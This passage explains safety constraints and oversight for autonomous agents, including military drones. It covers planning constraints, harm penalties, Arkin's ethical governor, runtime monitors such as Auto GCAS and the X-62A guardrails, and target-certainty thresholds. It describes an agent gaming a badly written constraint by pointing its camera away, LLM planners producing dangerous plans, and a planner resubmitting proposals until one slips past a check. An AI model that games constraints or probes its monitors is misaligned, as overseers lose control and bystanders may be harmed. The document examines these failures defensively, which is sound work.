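In the example, the constraint is that every file must be on a backup tape or still on the disk. The planner is trying to free disk space and considers deleting a file called paper.tex. This would break the constraint because the file isn't on tape.

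The planner can disavow an effect that was already true at the start, because the action then changes nothing. This doesn't apply to deleting paper.tex, which exists at the start. The planner can confront a conditional effect by adding a step that makes the condition false before the action runs, but deleting a file always removes it. It can evade the violation by making the constraint hold in another way, here by copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it. It can also refuse the action and search for another way to free up space.

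The same procedure works for clearing a road. Suppose cattle are blocking the road ahead of the trucks, and two children are crossing the field beside it. Aircraft C must clear the road, and its planner finds that sounding a siren through the loudspeaker would do it. In the planner's model, the siren also makes the cattle stampede across the field if C is flying low. The designer's constraint is that the cattle must be calm or the field must be empty.

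If the cattle were already stampeding when C received the task, the planner could disavow the effect and use the siren. To confront it, the planner has C climb first, so that the siren moves the cattle without panicking them. To evade the violation, C uses the loudspeaker to call the children out of the field, waits until they have left, and then sounds the siren. If none of this is possible, the planner refuses the siren and looks for another method, such as asking the herder to move the animals. If it finds none, the trucks have to wait because the road is still blocked.

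An agent that can't find a plan whose side effects it knows to be safe can also ask its user which of the doubtful ones are acceptable. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, describes how to do this in as few questions as possible. C has lost its link to the captain, so it would have needed to ask before take-off.

Checking an action against a constraint takes little computation. The time it takes grows in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of effects the action has and c is the number of terms in the constraint. The siren has two effects and the cattle constraint has two terms, so the planner makes about four comparisons. A hundred constraints of that size would need about four hundred comparisons, which a computer can make in almost no time.

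The number of plans the planner will have to try is harder to predict. Refusing actions can speed up the search by leaving fewer options to explore, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, and the search may never end. An aircraft with limited fuel therefore needs a time limit for planning and a safe action to take if time runs out.

### What the method assumes

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that its actions have entirely predictable effects, and that only the agent changes the world. They called the need for complete information and an otherwise unchanging world the most important problem left to solve.

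None of these assumptions holds in the valley. A third child may be lying in the grass where the camera can't see. The cattle may stampede even if C climbs first. After C has called the two children out of the field, one may run back for a dropped bag. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that a valid plan can lose its preconditions while the agent is carrying it out, so the agent still needs protection at that stage.

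The planner also checks only the effects listed in each action's description. Weld and Etzioni's method requires that list to include every change the action makes, because the planner doesn't deduce indirect consequences. If cutting a power line also stops the ventilators in a clinic, a constraint protecting the patients won't prevent that harm unless the designer has listed the effect. This is a serious gap for a military planner, because the proportionality rule covers foreseeable indirect harm.

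A badly written constraint can fail even when the planner obeys it. Suppose the designer forbids sounding the siren while the camera shows anyone in the field. The agent could then satisfy the constraint by pointing the camera elsewhere. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI agents, recommends having the agent treat its written objective as an uncertain guide to what the designer wanted, and plan cautiously. This usually means the agent does less on its own.

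The definition of dont-disturb has another weakness, in the condition "if C(x) is true in W₀". Weld and Etzioni included this condition so that constraints could never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing makes nothing false and so satisfies them all. But the condition also means that the planner forbids only new violations. Suppose the constraint is that people must be out of the trucks' path, and a boy is asleep on the road when C receives its task. The constraint is already false for the boy, so it doesn't protect him. Even if he wakes up and walks to the verge, a later action in the same plan could put him back in danger without breaking any rule, because the planner always compares with the state at the start.

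A newer formulation can represent someone who is already in danger. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) added a danger counter to an ordinary planning problem. Each dangerous action raises the counter if certain conditions hold, and a plan is safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter at or below a set maximum. The counter can start above zero, and some actions can lower it. If it starts at one because the sleeping boy is in danger, and the maximum is zero, the planner has to find an action that removes the danger, such as waking him with the loudspeaker.

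Used this way, the counter has its own weakness, because it adds dangers together and only its final value matters. A plan that rescues the boy and endangers a girl could end with the same total as one that does neither. A separate counter for each person would fix that, but a danger that arose and passed mid-plan would still go unnoticed. Zhang, Qu and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by starting the counter at zero and treating any danger as a failure.

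### Harm through inaction

Weld and Etzioni called an agent "vigilant" if it also obeys Asimov's ban on harm through inaction. They suggested a simple way to write this duty, in which each constraint names whose actions it covers. The agent watches only its own behaviour if the constraint says "self", but tries to stop anybody from breaking the constraint if it says "everyone".

They saw several problems with their own suggestion. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it may undo something they wanted. People would probably find its interventions extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might prevent.

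Constraints can also conflict once inaction can break one of them, because doing nothing no longer satisfies them all. B faces such a conflict when only force can stop gunmen from killing a driver. The planner then has to rank the duty not to harm against the duty to prevent harm. To apply that ranking, B has to predict what the gunmen, the driver and the soldiers would each do if it stayed out of the fight. A planner that assumes nobody else acts can't make that prediction.

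A more practical option is to replace the general duty with a short list of specific ones, each with a clear trigger. For example, if A sees someone lying still near the road, it must record the position and send it when the link returns. If C sees people walking towards the trucks' path, it must warn them. A planner can check whether its plan contains these actions. The list will miss some emergencies, but it limits how much of the mission the agent may give up to help.

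### Putting a price on harm

A designer can penalize harm rather than forbid it, and have the planner pick the plan with the best total score. This lets the planner compare bad options, but a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training agents through rewards, warns that an agent with a 100-point penalty for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere.

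Suppose C's planner gets 50 points for each truck that arrives on time. If C sounds the siren at once, all eight trucks will be on time, but the cattle will endanger one child. If C waits for the field to empty, only five trucks will be on time, and nobody will be in danger.

| Case | Penalty for endangering a child | Score for the siren | Score for waiting | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
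| Eight trucks | 100 | 400 − 100 = 300 | 250 | Siren |
| Eight trucks | 200 | 400 − 200 = 200 | 250 | Wait |
| Sixteen trucks, ten on time if C waits | 200 | 800 − 200 = 600 | 500 | Siren |
| Eight trucks, 10% chance of endangering the child | 200 | 400 − 20 = 380 | 250 | Siren |

The 200-point penalty protects the child in one case but fails when the convoy gets longer, although the danger to the child is the same. It also fails when harm is less likely. With a 10% chance of harm, the penalty would have to exceed 1,500 points before the planner chose to wait. If a designer set it at a million, a risk of one in ten thousand would subtract 100 points, the value of two trucks. The planner would start giving up deliveries over risks that may be only errors in its estimates.

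A dont-disturb constraint can't be traded off against other goals, so no number of trucks can justify violating it. It also lets the planner stop at the first acceptable plan. Weld and Etzioni decided against numerical penalties because finding the best plan may require examining every plan. But if every plan violates a constraint, their planner rejects them all without identifying which would do the least harm.

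Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, combined the two. Their planner drives a simulated car around a small town and gives each broken traffic rule between one and three penalty points. It normally minimizes penalties first and then time, but reverses the order in an emergency. On one journey, the normal plan took 67 time units and broke no rules, while the emergency plan took 30 and incurred 15 penalty points.

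So in an emergency, no penalty could have made the car stop for pedestrians if stopping took longer. Tummala and Inclezan added a hard constraint that rejects any plan that breaks the rules about pedestrians and school buses. In one emergency test, the car stopped for people crossing the street, whereas an earlier planner without the constraint drove on. But the car had reached the crossing at 85 miles per hour on a street with a limit of 25. The constraint protected pedestrians only once they were crossing, so the car could still speed past someone about to step out.

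Finding the best plan was also slow. On an ordinary computer, the planner took about 4 to 19 seconds to solve each traffic problem, even though the town had only fourteen locations. That may be fast enough before take-off, but it is too slow for an aircraft reacting to a child who has just run into a field.

For dilemmas in which every option harms someone, Tummala and Inclezan let the people in charge replace the hard constraint with an instruction to minimize harmful violations. In a weapon, it matters a great deal who can make this change, because if B could make it alone whenever it found no permitted plan, the constraint would disappear in exactly the situations it was meant for. The captain could decide before take-off which constraints, if any, may be relaxed. If no plan satisfies the others, B needs a default, such as locking its weapon and continuing to watch.

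### When actions have uncertain effects

In 2001 David Pynadath and Milind Tambe responded to Weld and Etzioni's call with a method for agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. They used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and reward of every outcome. The planner uses this model to produce a policy, which gives an action for every situation the agent might reach rather than a single sequence of actions. If the cattle don't move, the policy already gives C's next action.

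Standard methods choose the policy with the highest expected reward. Pynadath and Tambe changed the calculation so that the policy must also obey explicit constraints, and proved the new algorithm correct. Their four types of constraint could require behaviour as well as forbid it. A rule that B must lock its weapon when the trucks arrive would be a requirement, as would the short list of duties to help people.

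Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) tested the approach on Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for an office. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* reports that a research group used the assistants for more than six months, during which the software made many thousands of decisions about whether to act alone or hand control to a person. Users sometimes wanted to override its reasoning, for example to ensure that it always left certain decisions to them. This is good evidence that people want firm limits even on software that usually makes sensible trade-offs, but an office is an easy place to test those limits. The proof that the policy obeys its constraints also applies only to the model. If the model leaves out the chance that a child runs back into the field, the policy can obey every constraint in the model and still hurt the child.

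Many current researchers train agents with a related model, the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps reward and harm in separate accounts. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, J_R, among those whose expected harm, J_C, stays within a budget d. A common training method maximizes

*J_R − λ(J_C − d)*

and raises λ whenever the estimated harm is over budget. λ is a price on harm, as in the table, but it keeps rising until the agent stops overspending, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right number.

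However, the budget limits only an average. With a budget of 0.01 endangered people per mission, a policy can endanger one person in every hundred missions and still comply. *Physical AI* notes that such a limit can't certify any individual action, and that errors in training can push even the average over budget. The law of war allows no quota of attacks on civilians, and commanders have to judge proportionality for each attack rather than on average. A budget of zero would bring back the hard constraint, but in a place like the valley, there may be no useful policy with zero risk.

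*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, compares other ways to limit risk and finds that no method is best overall. A planner can keep the probability of harm below a threshold, which is useful only if the probabilities are credible. It can limit the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases, but this requires estimating rare disasters from little data. It can guard against every possibility in a chosen set, if the designer can justify the set. Or it can check that the agent will always have a way to stay safe despite disturbances up to a certain size, but this can take too much computation.

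Guarding against a whole set of possibilities looks most promising for the children in the field. Nobody knows the probability that a child will turn back, but a designer can assume a sensible maximum running speed for a child and have C keep the cattle far enough away. There is no similar limit on what an armed stranger might decide to do.

An agent can have several kinds of limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a drone should avoid collisions at every moment, keep a battery reserve over the whole mission, and meet limits on communication delays statistically. Similarly, the captain's ban on attacking the clinic should hold at every step, while an hourly budget would be enough for engine noise over the village.

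### Agents that change their own plans

A designer can check a plan thoroughly before take-off, but the check may no longer apply once the agent learns something and changes the plan. Freezing the software avoids this but stops the agent from adapting. Diana Gordon, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed checking again after every change. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) represents each plan as a diagram of states, such as "watching" or "warning", with rules for moving between them. Before anyone uses the agent, a program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach for violations of the safety rules. If it finds one, it returns an example of the failure, and the designer repairs the plan. Once in use, the agent repeats the check each time it adapts. If the check fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan.

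Checking plans quickly is difficult because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each aircraft's plan has twenty states, three aircraft have 8,000 combinations, but ten have about ten trillion. Gordon found two ways to save time. Some kinds of change can never break certain kinds of rule, so the agent can make them without a new check. For example, a change that only removes options from a plan can't add a forbidden sequence of actions. For other changes, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only the affected parts. In tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything from scratch.

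Gordon assumed that each agent knows what the relevant others have just done, either by watching them or through messages. Jamming could make this assumption false for the three aircraft. The rules in the study concerned the order of actions, so a checker can prove that C never sounds the siren before giving a warning, but not that the children heard the warning. Gordon left repairing failed plans to future research, so an aircraft using the method would need a verified plan to fall back on.

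### Planners that have to work out the danger themselves

Many robots now get their plans from large language models, which can propose a sensible plan without a designer first listing the effects of every action. A designer could also leave out the safety constraints and rely on the model's general knowledge. Zhang, Qu and colleagues tested whether that would be safe by giving 23 models 1,044 difficult planning tasks, mostly from everyday settings. The task descriptions included relevant facts, such as a child standing near a table, but didn't identify the dangerous actions. In one example, a robot had to put down a knife, and could achieve the goal by either leaving it on the table or putting it in a drawer.

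The best planner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. Among open-weight models, larger ones were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. These tests date from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

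The safe plans weren't especially difficult. A typical task among the 12,279 took about five actions, and the safe version needed one more, much like copying a file before deleting it. The researchers had kept only tasks for which conventional planning software could find a safe plan when given the danger conditions in writing. The language models had to recognise the danger themselves, and being good at planning didn't ensure that they would. A language model planning for C should therefore also get the cattle constraint in writing, and separate software should check its plans against that constraint.

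## Checking each use of force before it happens

A planner with good constraints can still propose a harmful action, because its model of the world is incomplete or it is a trained model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. A designer can guard against this by putting a separate check between the agent's decision and its weapon. The check can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to recognise bad actions, not find good ones.

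*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the best-known check of this kind, named after the governor that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses actions and the hardware that carries them out, so engineers can add it to an existing robot. It examines only lethal force, so if aircraft C proposed sounding its siren beside nervous cattle, the governor would allow it, and the children in the field would depend on the constraints in C's planner.

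### How the governor decides

The governor's software first turns the sensor data, map, mission orders and proposed attack into simple statements of evidence, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It does this again for every new proposal, so the governor doesn't rely on outdated information about the scene.

Next, the governor retrieves its stored rules. Each rule is either a prohibition on lethal force or an obligation to use it. Rules from the law of war stay in a long-term store, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the current mission go into a short-term store. Each rule comes with an explanation in plain language, a marker showing whether it is active, and a logical condition. The prohibition that protects cultural property, for example, applies if

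*the target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark.*

The governor then tests all the active rules. If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations, it permits force only if

*every F is false and at least one O is true.*

The second half of this condition is stricter than the law of war, which lets soldiers attack a lawful target but rarely requires them to. A robot with this governor can attack only if nothing forbids it and somebody has ordered attacks on that kind of target. In the valley, once the captain removes the order about returning fire, B has no obligations on its list. The governor then blocks every attack B proposes, even if no prohibition applies.

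Missing evidence affects prohibitions and obligations differently. If a new clinic isn't on the map, the evidence contains no statement about a medical facility. Software that treats missing statements as false, as simple logic programs usually do, then finds that the prohibition doesn't apply, and the attack can go ahead. When evidence for an obligation is missing, the same software treats the obligation as unmet, and the governor blocks the attack. A designer could make the prohibitions just as cautious by requiring positive evidence of safety, such as confirmation from the past day that there is no clinic nearby.

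If the rules permit force, the governor estimates the harm the attack would do. It looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep the harm within a limit that depends on the target's importance. If it finds no such combination, it blocks the attack.

After blocking an attack, the governor reports the rule responsible to the planner and the operator, and the robot resumes its mission. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies them as a non-combatant and requests that friendly forces take them prisoner. In the valley, the captain would receive the report only after the link returned, but B's planner would receive it immediately and could propose another attack.

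An imperfect check is more likely to let a harmful proposal through if the planner can keep submitting new ones. Suppose the check wrongly passes one harmful proposal in a hundred. If the planner submits fifty different harmful proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The designer should therefore limit how many times the planner may try again.

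### The cemetery and the hospital

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy forces inside two zones. They set the aircraft's other software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In the first scenario, the aircraft found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers were inside a permitted zone and the aircraft had identified them, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. Attacks near landmarks were prohibited, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason to the planner.

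This was the intended answer, but it depended on the location. The rule that blocked the attack didn't cover mourners, some of whom could have been civilians. If the soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field, that rule wouldn't have applied.

The second scenario tested the harm estimate. For this, each target has a level of military necessity from 1 to 5, which a person assigns. The governor looks up how much harm to people and property around the target, or collateral damage, that level allows:

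| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The researchers made up these values for the demonstration. At level 5 the table forbids nothing, so whoever assigns that level has already made the proportionality judgment.

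The aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition covered the convoy, and the mission included an obligation to attack enemy convoys, so the governor went on to choose a weapon and firing position. It rejected positions that would have damaged the hospital, because a prohibition protected it, or the apartment building, because the harm would have been too great for a target of this importance. It accepted a position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

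The researchers had set military necessity for the whole area at 2, although they later called it moderate. At level 2 the table allows only low collateral damage, so the program must have classified a possible death in the taxi as low collateral damage.

The demonstration showed that the governor's logic could run and produce the intended answers in a simulation. It didn't measure how often the governor would be wrong. The harm estimates were hypothetical, and the researchers called accurate target identification a major assumption of their work. If the aircraft had mistaken a bus full of civilians for a military truck, the governor would have put the bus through the same steps as the convoy.

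### A search that stops too early

The published procedure for limiting harm has four steps:

1. Take the weapon that is most effective against the target.
2. Consider every firing position from which it would stop the target, leave out those that break a prohibition, and keep the one with the least expected harm.
3. If that harm is acceptable for the target's level of necessity, approve the attack.
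4. If it isn't, move on to a less effective weapon and repeat. If there are no weapons left, block the attack.

The procedure compares positions but accepts the first weapon whose harm is tolerable. Suppose the target has necessity level 3, which allows medium harm. The most effective weapon would cause medium harm from its best position, while the next one would stop the target without hurting any civilians. The governor would approve the first weapon without examining the second.

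This could have happened with the taxi. The simulated aircraft also carried a less powerful weapon, which might have spared the people inside or might have failed to stop the convoy. The procedure did not require checking either possibility.

The legal duty to take precautions applies even when the expected harm isn't excessive, so an attack that passes step 3 could still break the law if a less harmful weapon was feasible.

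To fix this, the governor should consider every permitted combination of weapon and position that would probably stop the target, find the one with the lowest expected civilian harm, and only then compare that harm with the limit. With four weapons and a thousand positions, this takes at most four thousand estimates. Someone still has to decide how likely "probably" means, because a weak first attack may fail and lead to a second one.

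The researchers wrote that the estimate of harm covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces, but they didn't explain how to weigh these against each other. If the program adds them together, it could rank a position that kills fewer enemy soldiers above one that kills fewer civilians, even though the legal tests count only harm to civilians and their property.

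Even if the procedure checks every weapon and firing position, it never compares attacking now with waiting. The convoy may drive away from the hospital in ten minutes, or the taxi may leave.

### Objections and Arkin's replies

Critics of the governor have mostly attacked its assumptions, above all that other software will correctly recognize protected persons. Arkin expected machines to become good enough at this eventually. Until they do, the governor can apply the rules correctly to a false description of the scene.

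Another objection concerns proportionality. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, separates the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least unintended damage from the hard problem of deciding whether the target justifies force at all. The governor is designed to handle the easy problem and uses a table for the hard one. Arkin answers in Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017) that a human assigns the military necessity. That keeps a person involved, but the assigned level can become outdated during the mission.

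Critics also doubt that anyone can write the law of war as a list of conditions. Arkin agreed that nobody could yet capture all of it, and told the interviewer that the system should apply only the rules relevant to narrow missions, such as clearing a building or finding a sniper. This is a reasonable way to shorten the list of rules, but even a narrow mission can be complicated, because a family may be hiding in the building that soldiers need to clear.

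People can also overrule the governor. In *Ethical Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, Arkin explained that an operator could insist on an attack the robot had refused if two people signed off on it. Military lawyers would receive a message for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. An override can correct a mistaken refusal, but it also lets two people carry out an attack that the governor was right to refuse.

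The Army Research Office funded the three-year project with a $300,000 grant. Arkin got little or no feedback afterwards and didn't know whether the Defense Department would use the design. He told Robohub that the prototype was a proof of concept never meant for service, and that it was just one way to build such a system. The team left out learning in the field because they feared the robot would start to generalise its targets. That choice still makes sense, because a fixed set of rules can check the proposals of a planner that learns, and engineers don't have to rewrite the rules each time the planner changes.

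### Monitors that take control

The governor examines one proposed attack at a time. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that watches an agent in operation and overrides the agent when it is about to break a limit. Aircraft have used such monitors for years, with a much better record than any system built to judge the use of force.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes a monitored system with three main parts. A primary controller, which can be a person or an AI, flies the aircraft. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with the safety limits. A backup controller can perform a simple manoeuvre that restores safety. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup thoroughly, and don't have to repeat that work when they change the primary controller.

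The monitor has to act before the limit is reached. Suppose a truck is driving towards a wall at speed v and can brake at a constant rate a. It needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is safe only if

*v²/2a ≤ d,*

where d is the distance to the wall. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that take off 5 metres per second every second, the truck needs 40 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, the truck hasn't hit anything yet but no longer has a way to avoid it. The monitor must therefore brake while the truck still has at least 40 metres left.

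The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

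*Auto GCAS*, a page by co-developer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because its count is older. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which an F-16 pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes cause three quarters of F-16 fatalities.

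The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. To find out when a pull-up would feel unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers decided the system should step in only during the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery was still possible.

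Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should almost never close on a person, even if this means they sometimes reopen for no reason. A weapon that might hit a bystander is more like the lift doors, so its check should err towards blocking fire. However, a driver may die while a false alarm keeps the weapon locked.

The monitor on aircraft B should also respond to a fault differently from Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene if a system it depends on has failed, which makes sense because a pilot is still flying the aircraft. B's monitor should lock the weapon after a fault, because if it stood down, the weapon would have no check.

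### Trials on the X-62A

The US Air Force has tested AI pilots behind similar protections on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first flights in which AI flew an F-16 in a simulated close-range fight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and ACE stands for Air Combat Evolution.

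The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI, but never had to during the fights. The officials in Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) declined to say how many fights the AI won, and one said the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe.

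Besides the safety pilots, the aircraft had "safety trips", automatic limits that guard it against dangerous commands. Bill Gray, one of the pilots, told The Air Current that these protected the aircraft so well that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. The AI therefore may not always have flown safely by itself, even if the pilots never used their switch.

A trip that suddenly takes control can also ruin the manoeuvre it interrupts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, usually a level turn away from the boundary. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path is h. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

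*command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh).*

The constant β sets how early the monitor starts to intervene. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. As h shrinks to zero, λ rises to one and the backup takes over. For example, the backup supplies about 5% of the command when βh is 3 and about half when βh is 0.7.

A human pilot flew the tests and tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. Guardrails completed all fourteen test points over five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and stopped the pilot from crossing a virtual fence. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because Singletary and colleagues had limited the commanded g-force rather than the actual g-force, and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than their model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot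 kept pushing against the altitude limits.

The mathematical guarantee in this work applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point flying without wind. The flights are good evidence that this approximation is close enough for altitude and location, and the overshoots show why a designer should set the limit slightly short of the real danger.

Testing has since moved to more complex tasks. In April 2026 AI agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 such interceptions over eight flights. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel programme tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep the aircraft within limits that its users set, but gives no results for the rules. By July, AI was also flying modified standard F-16s with a pilot on board who could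 take back control by flipping a switch, a safeguard that Aircraft B lacks because it carries nobody. DARPA (2026) quotes the programme's manager as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

### Why height is easier to check than surrender

Auto GCAS works well because the hazard is measurable. The monitor can measure the aircraft's height, use a terrain map that hardly changes, and apply physics to predict the aircraft's path over the next few seconds. From these, it can calculate how much margin is left and when to intervene.

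No instrument measures whether someone is a civilian, so a monitor would have to infer it from clothing, behaviour and surroundings, as the agent does. The monitor also couldn't calculate a margin, because a gunman may become a protected person within a second by dropping the rifle, with no gradual change from which a model could predict it. A high confidence score from an image classifier doesn't provide a margin either, because it doesn't show how soon the person's status could change.

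The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose each misses 5% of surrenders. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of surrenders (0.05 × 0.05). But if they use the same camera and learned from similar pictures, they may be wrong about the same people, and the combined rate could be close to 5%. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because its terrain map doesn't depend on what the pilot can see.

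For aircraft B, a monitor could enforce some limits far more reliably than others:

| Limit | What the monitor uses | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the airspace over the village | Position and speed | Faulty or jammed satellite navigation |
| Lock the weapon one hour after take-off | A clock | Very little |
| Lock the weapon when the link fails | Time since the last valid message | A link that keeps dropping and returning |
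| Never attack a person who is surrendering | A camera and a trained classifier | The same things that mislead the agent |

The first three limits reduce the number of situations in which B could hurt somebody. They don't require the monitor to understand people, so engineers can test them much as they would test an altitude limit. The fourth still needs the best classifier available, but the designer shouldn't describe it as a guarantee.

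### Checks during the action

An action can become dangerous after the check has approved it. A child may run towards a target while a weapon is on its way, or a person may step in front of a moving robot arm. Attackers have a legal duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so the check should continue as long as anyone or anything can still stop the action.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares checks before and during actions in a simulation of a robot arm on a moving base. The system can allow a proposed action, modify it, deny it or refer it to a person. For example, if people are nearby, it might let the arm pick something up but at a lower speed. It then monitors the action and can pause it, stop it or return the robot to a safe position.

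The new system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. Two other methods that checked only in advance did equally well, but detected none of the violations that arose later. The new system detected 61.3% of those. With it, the robot carried on unsafely after 22.2% of violations, down from 100%.

These results support continuous checking, but they don't show how well a real robot would detect danger. The researchers set the probability of detection at between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the environment, with an average of 0.6, so a result of 61.3% mostly reflects that choice. The detection rates for different hazards, such as 73.5% for excessive speed and 24.8% for people who came too close, also depend partly on the settings. The researchers configured the system to ignore nearby people in most environments and to check for them only where the settings marked them as expected.

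Qin and colleagues also proved that no action could reach the robot without going through the checks. The proof does not guarantee that the checks give the right result. In one set of a thousand trials, 17 unauthorised actions got through because the rules did not flag them as wrong for the situation.

Ignoring people in some environments would be especially dangerous in the valley. If someone labelled the strip along the road free of civilians before take-off, a monitor with similar settings wouldn't check for a farmer who walked into it later. B's monitor should watch for people everywhere, even if this makes it interrupt the mission more often.

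## Deciding when the agent cannot be sure who is there

A check on the use of force depends on knowing who the target is, and the ethical governor relies on other software to identify the target correctly. But that software produces a probability, such as a 90% chance that a person is a fighter, so somebody has to decide what the agent may do with that number.

The usual tool is a certainty threshold, the minimum confidence in an identification that the agent needs before it may use force. A person sets the threshold before launch, as Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and the weapon then compares its confidence in each detection with it. Reaching the threshold doesn't make an attack lawful, because the target may still be outside the permitted area or too close to a school.

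In the valley, B's weapon stays locked while the link is down. The aircraft still have to decide whether to warn, follow or report the four people by the pickup. A mistaken warning does far less damage than a mistaken shot, so each kind of action needs its own threshold.

### Why half of the flagged people can be civilians

Suppose an aircraft's detector scans 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters. It flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. On average, that is 47.5 fighters and 47.5 of the 950 civilians, so a flagged person is 50% likely to be a fighter, not 95%.

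| Group | Fighters | Civilians | Chance that a person in the group is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the aircraft sees | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged once | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| Flagged again by an independent look | 45.1 | 2.4 | 95% |
| Flagged again by a look that repeats the first one's errors | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |

The share of fighters among the people seen is called the base rate. It combines with the detector's result like this:

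*odds after a flag = odds before it × (chance of flagging a fighter ÷ chance of flagging a civilian).*

For this detector, the fraction in brackets is 95 ÷ 5, or 19. The odds that a person is a fighter start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. One flag makes them even, and a second, independent flag makes them 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

The probability that a person is a fighter after one flag depends on the base rate. If 3 of the village's 300 people are fighters, it is about 16%. In an evacuated trench line where 95% of the people are fighters, it is more than 99%. The certainty threshold therefore has to apply to this probability rather than to the detector's accuracy, which is the same in both places.

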